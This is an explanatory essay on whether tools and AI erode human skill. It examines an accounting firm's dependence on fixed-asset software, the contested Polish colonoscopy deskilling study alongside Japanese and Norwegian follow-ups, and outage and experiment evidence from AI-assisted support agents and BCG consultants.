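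Amy, by contrast, had not done this work before the program and so lacked the manual skills to begin with, as Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain in the 2018 paper, where she appears as Accountant 2. Mary also started around the time the program came in, or later if her listed five years at the firm are counted back from the first interviews in 2016. Both could handle standard depreciation but never learned the finer points, so most of their skill gap came from never learning the work rather than forgetting it.

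The 2023 article nevertheless describes all four as having experienced skill erosion, which it defines broadly enough to include "the inhibited development of relevant knowledge" as well as forgetting. Later retellings have dropped this distinction. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (June 2026) reports that the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks after more than a decade with the system. But Amy had not forgotten them, and the researchers describe this kind of accounting as notoriously complex.

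The difference matters for interpreting the missed allocations. Amy said they hadn't known that the program made the allocations, or that anyone needed to make them. She had never learned this step. For Sue and John, the omission is the best evidence of forgetting in the case, provided they had once made the allocations themselves rather than having the older module do it.

The interviews can't show how much skill the accountants lost, because nobody tested them before 2008. The evidence that the firm had enough skill then is people's memories, and other details suggest the starting point was not very high. Errors in the reports were frequent before the program, and accountants routinely answered questions from the tax office. Some of the trouble after 2015 may therefore have been a return to the old error rate. The work was also harder than before 2008, because the new system lacked the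 customised module the accountants had used then. The rules had changed too, as they do every year. Even an accountant who remembered everything she knew in 2008 would have been out of date, so part of her shortfall would be knowledge she never gained.

What people say years later also depends on what they want and what they are asked. The accountants wanted the program back, which gave them a reason to stress how badly they managed without it. But they were legally responsible for their clients' records, and few professionals like to admit that they cannot do their job. In the 2017 interviews, the researchers avoided the term "skill erosion" unless the interviewee raised it. However, one question on their list for the final round, in 2020, was why the program had reduced the accountants' ability to handle complex cases, which assumes that it had.

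The case is much stronger as evidence of dependence. The firm sent out balance sheets that did not match and had to pay the vendor to correct them, and this evidence doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of their own skill. The researchers chose this firm because the loss had already come to light, so the case doesn't show how common such losses are. In 2018 they suggested comparing similar firms that had all used the same software, some of which had since dropped it.

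Interviews about generative AI have the same weakness of recording only what people perceive about their skills. *Skill Development, Maintenance, Erosion, and Revaluation*, a study of 38 knowledge workers in the Netherlands, found that some felt their skills had eroded while others noticed little or no change.

### How a firm can lose a skill that nobody forgets

A firm can also lose a skill when the people who have it leave. In a hypothetical example, ten accountants at a firm each score 80 out of 100 on a test of fixed asset accounting by hand. The firm then brings in a program, and over the next ten years four of them leave and the firm hires four beginners.

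| | Number | Score at the start | Ten years later, with the program | Ten years later, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants who stay | 6 | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| Accountants who leave, then their replacements | 4 | 80 | 20 | 70 |
| Team average | 10 | 80 | 44 | 76 |

The team's average falls by 36 points. Forgetting by the six who stayed explains 12 of them (6 × 20 ÷ 10). Another 20 points are skill the replacements never acquired, because they have reached only 20 and would have reached 70 by doing the work themselves (4 × 50 ÷ 10). The last 4 points come from ordinary turnover, since even without the program the replacements would be a little behind the people they replaced. If the six had forgotten nothing, the average would still have dropped to 56.

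A withdrawal test of the whole team would give an average of 44 but could not show which of these had happened. The firm would need to know, because a refresher course might be enough for the six, while the four need to learn the work from the beginning.

Separating the two effects in real data requires records of individual workers, which most studies of organisations lack. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) uses such records from ambulance companies in Mississippi. It covers paramedics' work on about 613,000 calls to injured people between 1991 and 2005, and measures performance from 2001 onwards by how quickly crews got patients to hospital. A company kept about 70 per cent of the value of its experience from one quarter to the next, so about a quarter of it remained after a year. Paramedics who stayed kept about 77 per cent of the value of their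 own past experience each quarter, but the company kept only about 37 per cent of the value of departed paramedics' experience.

David and Brachet attribute about 62 per cent of the ambulance companies' forgetting to turnover and 38 per cent to individual skill decay, assuming that everyone who left was replaced by someone with no experience. Those shares can't be applied to accountants, because ambulance work has high turnover and the paramedics weren't using software that did their job for them. Earlier research on whether turnover makes organisations forget had mixed results.

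In an extreme example of skill loss, the US National Nuclear Security Administration had to delay refurbishing warheads for more than a year, partly because it no longer knew how to make a classified material codenamed Fogbank. According to a 2009 Government Accountability Office report, quoted in Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts*, the agency had kept few records of the process from the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

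The accounting firm had made a point of keeping one person's knowledge up to date, but this key user was unhappy that the software was withdrawn and left soon afterwards. The key user had presumably forgotten very little, but the firm lost that expertise just when it needed it. The team's average score would not have warned managers of this risk, because a team may need only one person who can handle the hard cases, and that person can resign. The firm has since tried to spread the knowledge across the team, with the team leader as a last resort, and had the accountants write manuals to preserve what they relearned for their successors.

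## Endoscopists after the introduction of AI polyp detection

Endoscopists are doctors who examine the gut with a flexible camera, and clinics count what they find. This leaves a better record than exists for the Finnish accountants, whom nobody tested before their software arrived.

In a colonoscopy, the doctor guides a camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly pulling the camera back out. The main targets are adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer and that the doctor can usually remove on the spot. The adenoma detection rate is the proportion of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers, but the rate also depends on the patients, because older people and men have more adenomas.

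AI polyp detection analyses the video during a colonoscopy and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, a growth on the lining of the colon. Some systems also sound an alert. The doctor then decides whether the marked spot is worth removing. The software takes over the task of noticing polyps, but it can only mark what the camera shows, so the doctor still has to expose the whole lining, including the parts behind folds. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which detection rose from 36.7 per cent without the software to 44.7 per cent with it.

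### The Polish study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors' unaided polyp detection changed after they began using AI. The data came from four Polish centres in a larger trial of AI in bowel cancer screening. Each centre installed the software between 25 November and 14 December 2021. After that, patients had colonoscopies with or without AI depending on the date. The equipment switched the software on or off automatically, so the doctors could not choose when to use it.

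The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI polyp detection was installed. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after installation, to give the doctors time to get used to the software. They also excluded any doctor who had not worked in both periods. The remaining 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They averaged 27.6 years of experience, but the statistical models count experience from graduation, so they may have spent fewer years performing colonoscopies.

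Before AI polyp detection was introduced, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, on days when they worked without it, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. After adjustment for the patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been.

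The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 before AI was introduced to 0.43 after, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.071). Advanced adenomas, the ones closest to becoming cancer, stayed level at 0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy. The doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after.

In one respect this is better evidence than anything from the airlines or the accounting firm, because it includes a measured baseline for the same people doing their ordinary work. It also rules out the possibility that the doctors never acquired the skill, since all 19 had finished their training long before and, as a group, had been finding adenomas at the higher rate a few months earlier. Scientific American reported the result as showing how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities, but that is true only if the doctors themselves got worse, and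 several other things changed that winter.

### Patients, workload and chance

The patients in the second period were different people from those in the first, and slightly younger, with a median age of 59 against 62. Men made up 45 per cent of them, against 38 per cent in the first period. Age matters because the doctors found adenomas in 36 per cent of patients aged 60 or over and only 15 per cent of younger ones. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age, but only by dividing patients into those under 60 and those 60 or over, so they counted a 30-year-old and a 59-year-old as the same. They also had no recorded reason for 35 per cent of the colonoscopies in the first period and 40 per cent in the second.

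Men have more adenomas, so the larger share of men should have raised detection rather than lowered it. The researchers say the same of the increased use of sedation, but in their data the rate was nearly the same with sedation (25.9 per cent) as without it (25.1 per cent). Detection also fell within each category of reason for the colonoscopy, although none of those falls was significant alone. Zhou thinks some confounding probably remains, and says the paper does not make clear whether all the later patients were assigned to a day without AI purely by chance.

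Another result hints that the difference may lie in the patients. Among those with at least one adenoma, the doctors found an average of 1.91 before and 1.92 after. If they had been missing more adenomas in all patients, that average should have fallen slightly too, because some patients with three would have had only two found. A larger share of patients with no adenomas would explain the pattern more naturally. The sample is too small to settle this, as the confidence interval on the difference runs from −0.36 to 0.34.

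The biggest disruption came from outside the clinics, when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022 for most of the year. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those done with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, argued in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the heavier workload could have lowered detection by leaving doctors tired or short of time.

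That may be right, but the count covers only diagnostic colonoscopies. Some of the extra ones presumably replaced the screening work that had stopped, so the doctors' total workload may have grown by much less. Evidence from Montreal also weakens the simplest version of the argument. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection* sorted 1,700 colonoscopies by their place in the doctor's working day. Without AI, the detection rate was 39.4 per cent in the first three procedures and 40.9 per cent in the fourth to seventh, so doctors did not get worse as the day went on. With AI, it dropped from 49.9 to 39.9 per cent. But a busy winter differs from a busy afternoon, and a doctor with a full waiting room might pull the camera out faster. The Polish centres had no record of how long each withdrawal took, so their data cannot show whether this happened.

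Chance could also account for part of the drop. The table gives each centre's detection rate without AI. The later rates were calculated by subtracting the earlier counts from the paper's totals.

| Centre | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they started highest. Shazia Siddique, a gastroenterologist at the University of Pennsylvania, concludes in UCSF's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* that the best performers are at the greatest risk. Budzyń and colleagues accept that regression to the mean could also explain the pattern, since a centre that has just had an unusually good three months tends to do worse in the next three even if nothing else changes. Regression to the mean explains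 the overall drop less well, because on its own it should have raised rates at the two low centres, and they fell slightly. Detection rates from the year before the study would show whether 28.4 per cent was typical of these clinics.

About two thirds of the drop also came from just five doctors, who did about a quarter of the colonoscopies. These five, the only women in the group, saw their detection rate fall from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4, a change small enough to be chance. Something peculiar to one or two clinics could therefore have produced much of the result.

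### Lost skill or lost vigilance

Even if the doctors did become worse at finding adenomas without AI, three months is very little time for them to have lost a skill built up over decades. In the studies that Tatel and Ackerman pooled, people who had stopped practising altogether took longer than that to lose half of their training gains. The Polish doctors were still practising without AI, which they did not use in nearly half of their colonoscopies in the second period (648 of 1,382).

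Budzyń and colleagues considered whether the doctors' skills might have drifted for reasons unrelated to AI, and answered that the skills of such experienced people were unlikely to change much over a short period. If that is true, it also counts against AI having eroded those skills in the same period. Their own explanation was about attitude. They supposed that people who rely on a decision aid become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they have to decide without it. Osmani likewise wondered whether the doctors had only changed their habits.

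With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients (186 of 734), a higher rate than on days without AI but lower than the 28.4 per cent before the software was introduced. If they had only become worse at noticing adenomas on the screen, the software should have made up for it, since it is designed to detect them. This suggests that either the doctors had become less thorough at exposing the lining, which the software doesn't help with, or something had changed for all patients, such as the waiting list or the pace of work. The difference between 28.4 and 25.3 per cent may be chance, as the adjusted odds ratio of 0.80 has a confidence interval from 0.63 to 1.02. But with both kinds of day combined, the clinics found adenomas in 24.0 per cent of patients after the software was introduced, also below the earlier rate.

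The evidence for a change in attention comes from an eye-tracking experiment. Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, had 21 people watch 29 colonoscopy videos with and without detection software, for a total of 1,218 viewings. The software spotted polyps faster than people did, but people reacted no faster with its help. With the software on, their eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen, and they mistook normal lining for a polyp more often. Troya and colleagues named deskilling as a possible consequence, but they measured gaze only while people watched recorded videos. This could explain the Polish result only if the doctors kept looking less when the software was off, and nobody tracked their eyes then. Budzyń and colleagues also cite a mammography experiment in which doctors detected fewer cancers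 when they expected AI support.

*Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, a summary by the American Gastroenterological Association (AGA), describes a randomised trial in Japan that suggests how much gaze alone can change the detection rate. An eye tracker on the monitor played a high tone while the doctor looked at the outer parts of the picture and a low tone otherwise. In 400 patients, doctors with this feedback found adenomas in 53.3 per cent and those without it in 39.2 per cent, with no significant difference in observation time. The doctors who improved were those who had seldom looked at the edges.

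A prompt about where to look therefore raised detection by 14 points, more than twice the Polish drop, without teaching anyone to recognise an adenoma. A six-point decline could easily happen without anyone losing skill. If the decline was real, this makes lost vigilance the more likely explanation, although the Polish study measured neither vigilance nor skill. A doctor could start looking carefully again the next morning, but would need practice to regain a lost skill.

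### Studies in Japan and Norway

Two other research groups have followed doctors who worked with and without AI, and neither found a decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a Japanese centre that had put the software in half of its examination rooms. They compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI and 2,356 without, matched on patient characteristics, from January 2021 to December 2023. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53. Detection without AI did not fall over the three years. Doctors who started with a detection rate of 25 per cent or more kept improving without AI, and the others stayed much the same.

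An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists, but notes that the study team included developers of the software and that the data came from a single centre. The editorial wrongly contrasts the result with a decline in Poland "especially among less experienced endoscopists", since all the Polish doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

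Three years is also long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, so a steady or rising rate could hide that they would have improved more without AI. Okumura's study could not detect this because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI.

A second dispute about the Japanese data concerns invasive cancers, which the doctors found more often without AI than with it. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, suggested that the software distracts doctors towards trivial growths. Okumura answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that there were only 31 such cancers without AI and 16 with it, and that doctors do not need the software to find lesions averaging two centimetres across. He attributed the gap to unmeasured differences between the patients. Both sides quote rates of 1.8 and 0.7 per cent, which appear to be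 shares of the lesions found, not of the patients. As shares of the 2,356 patients in each group, the cancers come to 1.3 and 0.7 per cent, a smaller but still noticeable gap. If Henry and East are right, the harm comes from working with the AI on and has little to do with lost skill.

The closest thing to a repeat of the Polish study is a Norwegian one, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. It measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure the Norwegian registry uses because it needs no laboratory result. Yuichi Mori was also an author of the Polish study.

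| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% of 1,075 | 26.7% of 1,088 | 27.2% of 1,045 |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% of 678 | 39.5% of 651 | 36.3% of 476 |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After it was removed, their rate was not significantly different from their starting rate, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' rate barely changed in any phase. Three of the six did worse at the end than at the beginning, and three did better.

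Pedersen and colleagues explain the difference from the Polish result by timing. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The effect may therefore wear off once doctors stop using the software. This fits lost vigilance better than lost skill, although doctors could also have regained a slightly rusty skill during the third phase, when the average experienced doctor performed about 170 colonoscopies.

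There are other ways to reconcile the two studies. The Norwegian study counted only polyps of at least 5 millimetres, and in Poland the number of advanced adenomas, which tend to be large, did not change. If the Polish doctors were missing mainly small adenomas, the Norwegian study would not have detected a similar decline. The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no benefit from the software, and some participants found its sound alert disturbing. If doctors paid little attention to the software, they would have no reason to lose skill by using it. Finally, the adjusted result for the inexperienced doctors (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.79 to 1.34) is too imprecise to exclude a modest loss, and some of them did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase.

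The inexperienced group matters because the Polish study did not cover learners. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis of five trials with 3,158 patients, concludes that AI helps such doctors while they use it, and that the priority for research is how they later perform without it. The seven Norwegians did not lose the skill they had, but it is unknown whether they would have improved more if they had worked without the software for those months.

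Budzyń and colleagues called for randomised crossover trials, in which chance decides whether a doctor works first with or without AI. The Norwegian doctors all went through the phases in the same order, so the effect of the software cannot be separated from any general trend over the period. As late as October 2026, the review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study, and listed time trends, changes in the patients and the season as possible explanations.

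### Skill reallocation and practice without the AI

In December 2025 the journal published letters about the Polish study, along with a reply. In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested a more benign explanation for the drop, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts. An endoscopist who trusts the software to notice polyps might put more effort into exposing the blind spots of the bowel, judging which growths matter and deciding what to do next. They see no harm in this as long as the institution preserves the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

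They write that the Polish study shows reallocation already happening, but the study contains no evidence of it, because nobody measured how well the doctors exposed the lining or judged what they found. The one relevant figure is evidence against it. If the doctors had left the spotting of polyps to the software and used the effort saved to expose more of the bowel, they should have found more adenomas with it than they used to find alone, but they found fewer. Reallocation could plausibly happen, particularly in a clinic that plans for it.

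The letter's practical advice does not depend on that reading. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately, and to schedule periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off. Levartovsky and Kopylov, two gastroenterologists in Tel Aviv, proposed something similar for trainees in another letter, along with formal assessments and specific teaching on serrated lesions. These flat growths look different from ordinary adenomas but can also become cancerous. The Polish detection rate does not include them, and Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed in their reply that a decline might be larger if it did, because they take more mental effort to spot. Levartovsky and Kopylov also worry that doctors who wait for the software's markings will stop searching systematically, and that the software gives no warning when part of the lining has gone unseen.

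AI-off sessions resemble Bainbridge's advice that operators take manual control for a while in every shift. But the Polish doctors already worked without the software in nearly half of their colonoscopies after it was introduced, and detection dropped in those colonoscopies. If AI caused the drop, that much regular unaided work did not prevent it.

AI-off sessions might still work if doctors treated them as practice, with a target and feedback on what they had missed. Siddique recommends something like this, which she calls "intentional vigilance with AI off". On the Polish AI-off days, by contrast, doctors were just doing their jobs without a tool they had on other days. The sessions are more reliably useful for measurement, because a clinic that never turns the software off cannot find out how its doctors perform without it. Mori told Scientific American that there is no established solution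 to deskilling.

In their reply, Budzyń and his co-authors described the study as hypothesis-generating and left open whether the effect is real. They also cited the European airline study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as an example of a similar effect in aviation, though that study did not follow the same pilots over time.

### An eroded control group

If working with AI makes doctors worse without it, many trials of the software have overstated its benefit. Budzyń and colleagues raised this possibility because these trials usually compare colonoscopies done with AI to colonoscopies done without it, and the doctors doing the latter may also be using AI on other patients.

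Write U for the detection rate before any exposure to AI, d for the loss in unaided detection that exposure causes, and A for the rate with the software on. A trial that has the same doctors working both ways measures

A − (U − d) = (A − U) + d

The first term on the right is what patients gain compared with the care they would have had if the software had never been introduced. The second is the drop in the control group's detection rate, which adds to the software's measured benefit. In the Polish figures, A is 25.3, U is 28.4 and d is 6.0. A trial run there after the installation would have shown a benefit of 2.9 points, even though detection with the software was 3.1 points lower than in the months before it was installed.

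This arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that d is an effect of the AI. If a change in patients or workload caused the fall from 28.4, it would have lowered the rate with the software as well, and the trial's 2.9 points would be the fair estimate. A randomised trial handles this better because such changes affect both of its groups. Zhou finds the argument hard to support without checking each trial's design to see whether the doctors in the control group had been using AI at all. Her own department at Stanford tried a detection system for three months, saw no significant difference and did not keep it.

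The best test is a comparison with doctors who do not have the software. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reported on such a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US Veterans Health Administration. The researchers compared 269 endoscopists at 42 randomly selected facilities that had received the devices with 547 endoscopists at 97 control facilities. Detection was significantly higher with the AI at every skill level. A device that the control facilities did not have cannot have eroded their doctors' skills, so skill loss in the control group does not explain the gain. However, the study compared detection with the device available, and the endoscopists at those 42 facilities could have become worse without it even as their results improved.

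## Customer-support agents and consultants without their AI assistant

The Polish endoscopists had decades of experience, so they had a lot of skill to lose and little to learn from the software. Many customer-support agents are still learning the job, since by industry estimates about 60 per cent of contact-centre agents leave each year. These newer agents have less skill to lose, and an assistant might teach them something.

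### An assistant that suggests replies

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large company that sells business software. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, and their customers owned small businesses in the United States. A typical chat took about 40 minutes, most of it spent working out what was wrong. The AI assistant in the study ran on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. It followed each chat and suggested replies and links to technical documents. Only the agent could see these suggestions, and the agent could use, edit or ignore them. The assistant's developer had trained it on past chats and given extra weight to those of the best agents.

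The company couldn't give everyone the assistant at once because each agent first needed a three-hour training session, only two people taught these sessions, and the budget capped the number of users. Agents on the same team got the assistant in different months, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. In total, 1,636 agents had it at some point during the study. The staggered introduction let the researchers compare how an agent's results changed after adoption with how results changed over the same months among agents without the assistant. They had to compare changes rather than levels because managers chose who went first, and the agents they chose were already resolving 2.0 issues an hour, against 1.7 for those who never got it.

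Agents with the assistant resolved 0.30 more issues an hour, an increase of about 15 per cent. The least skilled fifth gained about 36 per cent, and agents in their first month on the job gained 0.7 issues an hour. The most skilled fifth and those with more than a year's experience gained almost nothing, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, randomly assigned a similar assistant to its agents. The weakest agents again gained most, while customer ratings of the best agents fell and more of their customers came back with the same problem.

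All of these results come from agents who had the assistant, so they don't show what those agents could do alone. Neither does the study's comparison of new agents, in which those with the assistant reached 2.5 resolved issues an hour after two months, while those without it took eight to ten months.

### What happened during outages

The assistant sometimes stopped working for a few minutes to a few hours. On 10 September 2020, for example, a software engineer crashed it by running a load test. Normally 30 to 40 per cent of chats had no suggestions, but that morning almost 100 per cent had none. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the developer's records of the largest outages to find chats that agents had handled without help.

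These outages were in effect unannounced tests of how agents work without the assistant. The agents were doing their ordinary jobs, and they had a reason to keep trying because bonuses for meeting targets made up an estimated 20 to 40 per cent of their pay. The study compared the length of their chats during outages with the length of their chats before adoption. It adjusted for the calendar month and for each agent's time in the job, since new agents get faster even without the assistant.

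During outages, agents who had been using the assistant handled chats 15 to 25 per cent faster than before they adopted it, depending on how long they had used it. The appendix gives a separate estimate for each period since adoption, apparently in weeks, and the table groups these estimates.

| Weeks since adoption | Change in chat length, assistant working (minutes) | Change in chat length, outage (minutes) |
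|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | −4.1 to −4.8 | +0.8 to −3.5 |
| 6 to 11 | −3.3 to −4.4 | −2.8 to −8.7 |
| 12 | −3.5 | −2.0 |

The average chat lasted 42 minutes. In the first six weeks, none of the outage estimates differs significantly from zero at the 5 per cent level, but from the seventh week most do. When the assistant was working, the gain appeared at once and stayed about the same size.

*The Economics of Generative AI*, a summary published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, says the outages suggest that the system did not deskill the workforce. That is a reasonable reading, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. In several of the later weeks, agents saved about twice as much time without the assistant as others did with it. Learning alone is unlikely to explain that, so the chats during outages were probably different in some way, perhaps simpler. Brynjolfsson and colleagues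 acknowledge this possibility, and also that outages are rare and the estimates noisy.

The agents were also speeding up before they got the assistant. In the outage analysis, their chats ten weeks before adoption took about two minutes longer than those just before it, even after the adjustments. If that trend continued, it would explain part of the later gain. Speed was the only outcome the researchers could measure. They had no record of whether individual chats solved the customer's problem, so they could not tell whether agents had learned to diagnose faults or to end conversations sooner.

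The researchers then split the agents by how often they had followed the assistant's suggestions in their first month. The third who had followed them most often were up to 9.5 minutes faster during outages. The bottom third showed no consistent improvement, although the estimates range from 9 minutes slower to 9 minutes faster. Some of this difference may arise because the two groups seem to have been compared with different benchmarks. The analysis of the top third covers 1.22 million chats, which is possible only if it includes agents who never had the assistant, while the analysis of the bottom third covers 324,000, too few to include them.

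Tsipursky (2026) writes in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that the study suggested inexperienced employees retained what they had learned, but nobody split the outage results by experience. Novices have the most to learn, so their gains could hide a loss among veterans in the pooled results. One would look for skill loss among the best agents, who followed more and more suggestions over time even though the quality of their chats fell slightly. Still, the results make it unlikely that the assistant left the average agent slower.

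### Consultants doing data science

In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested whether AI could help people do work they had never been trained for. In spring 2024 they recruited consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and randomly chose half to get ChatGPT with GPT-4 and a short course in using it for technical problems. The other half got a course in using Google and sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Of the 986 consultants who signed up, 573 began and 487 finished, 260 with ChatGPT and 227 without.

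Each consultant did two of three tasks, with 90 minutes for each. The coding task was to clean and combine two data files in Python. The statistics task was to find mistakes in a proposed analysis and interpret its results, and the prediction task was to use past football matches to judge how predictable each match was. BCG's data scientists designed the tasks with researchers at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, so that the chatbot would help but would get the answer wrong on its own. More than 60 per cent of the consultants had never coded or knew only the basics. For comparison, 44 of the firm's data scientists did the same tasks without AI.

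| Task | Points below data scientists, without ChatGPT | Points below data scientists, with ChatGPT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 | 14 | 49 |
| Statistics | 32 | 12 | 20 |
| Prediction | 43 | 26 | 17 |

The paper's abstract gives the gain on the prediction task as 18 points. On the coding task, the remaining gap between the consultants with ChatGPT and the data scientists was small enough to be due to chance.

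Afterwards, both groups answered five questions on related topics, with instructions not to use ChatGPT.

| Question | Correct, control group | Difference for the ChatGPT group (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting rows of data in Python | 35% | +0.1 |
| Chance of three heads in three coin tosses | 91% | +2.5 |
| Whether scaling the data affects certain algorithms | 73% | +4.9 |
| Handling missing data | 80% | −0.4 |
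| Classifying a prediction problem | 78% | −7.5 |

None of the differences is significant at the 5 per cent level, and the two largest are in opposite directions. Wiles and colleagues compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, a wearable frame that makes its user stronger only while they wear it.

The result is convincing for what the study measured, because random assignment makes the two groups comparable and a benefit anywhere near 49 points would have shown up. But the five questions are a poor match for the tasks. The consultants never repeated the coding task without ChatGPT, so the study tests the effect of 90 minutes of assisted programming with one question about selecting rows. The coin question was too easy to show whether people had learned anything, since nine in ten people in the control group got it right.

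Consultants in the control group who had spent 90 minutes coding with the help of Google and Stack Overflow also did no better on the Python question than colleagues in that group who had done other tasks. Since neither group showed learning on this measure, the experiment can't show that ChatGPT stopped people from learning to code.

The question on classifying a prediction problem is a possible exception. In the control group, about 83 per cent of those who had done the prediction task answered it correctly, against 68 per cent of those who hadn't. Among consultants with ChatGPT, doing the task brought no benefit, and about 68 per cent of those who had done it were right. This looks like forgone growth, but it is one result out of five, and the result on the data-scaling question weakly suggests the opposite.

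When asked about four problems that GPT-4 could not solve, the ChatGPT group rated the model's chances of success 5 to 10 points higher than the control group did. A few hours of successful use seems to have made these consultants worse at judging when the tool will fail, which matters particularly for people who can do a task only with its help. Wiles and colleagues suggest adding someone with a deep understanding of data science to the team to check the work.

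### Gains that stay and skills that are borrowed

Two hypothetical workers, scored out of 100, show how these cases fit the earlier comparison of scores before the tool (S0), without it (SN) and after its removal (SA).

| Worker | S0 | SN | SA | Score with the tool | Erosion (S0 − SA) | Growth without the tool (SN − S0) | Shortfall (SN − SA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | 40 | 50 | 56 | 58 | −16 | 10 | −6 |
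| Consultant | 30 | 30 | 30 | 79 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent would have improved by 10 points just by doing the job. With the assistant she improved by 16, which left her 6 points better off, so she has forgone no skill. The consultant scores much higher with ChatGPT, but his own ability hasn't changed. His employer benefits from the better work for as long as he has ChatGPT, and his work on such tasks depends on it.

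The real studies support different parts of this table. For the agents, records from before adoption and an estimate of normal improvement based on other agents provide some evidence on all three scores, but only for speed. For the consultants, random assignment gives a good estimate of SN, but nobody asked the five questions beforehand, so S0 is missing. The shortfall is close to zero, but without S0 we can't tell whether both groups stayed the same or both learned a little.

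### Why the outcomes may differ

Length of use is the best-supported explanation for the difference between the agents and the consultants. During an outage in the first few weeks, agents were not reliably faster than before they had the assistant, and the clear gains came later. The consultants used ChatGPT for a few hours at most, and agents tested after a single day might have looked much like them. However, nobody randomly assigned agents to shorter or longer use, and Wiles and colleagues say only that longer practice would probably change their result.

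Repetition may matter as much as time. Agents with the assistant averaged 188 chats a month, and half of all chats were about either payroll and taxes or access to accounts, so a suggestion that worked in one chat could be useful in later ones. The consultants did two unrelated tasks once each and had no second attempt in which to apply what they had learned. Neither study varied how often people met the same kind of problem, so the role of repetition remains a guess.

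Tsipursky compares the agents with school pupils and hypothesizes that whether AI advice builds skill depends on what the user does with it. Someone who revises a suggested reply and sees how the customer reacts gets useful feedback, while someone who copies a complete solution skips the practice. The outage results support only part of this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted agents as following a suggestion when they copied it or typed something very similar, and the agents who did this most were the ones who improved. The researchers suggest that seeing the customer's reaction may matter more than rewriting the text, but agents chose how closely to follow the suggestions, and those who followed them most may have been quicker learners to begin with.

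The idea of copying doesn't fully fit the consultants either, because ChatGPT could not finish their tasks alone, though it could write most of the code. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and skills, distinguishes handing over a task from handing over the practice that builds the skill. The agents handed over relatively little practice, since on average they followed only 38 per cent of suggestions and often had none to follow. A consultant who couldn't write Python and let ChatGPT write it handed over nearly all of that practice.

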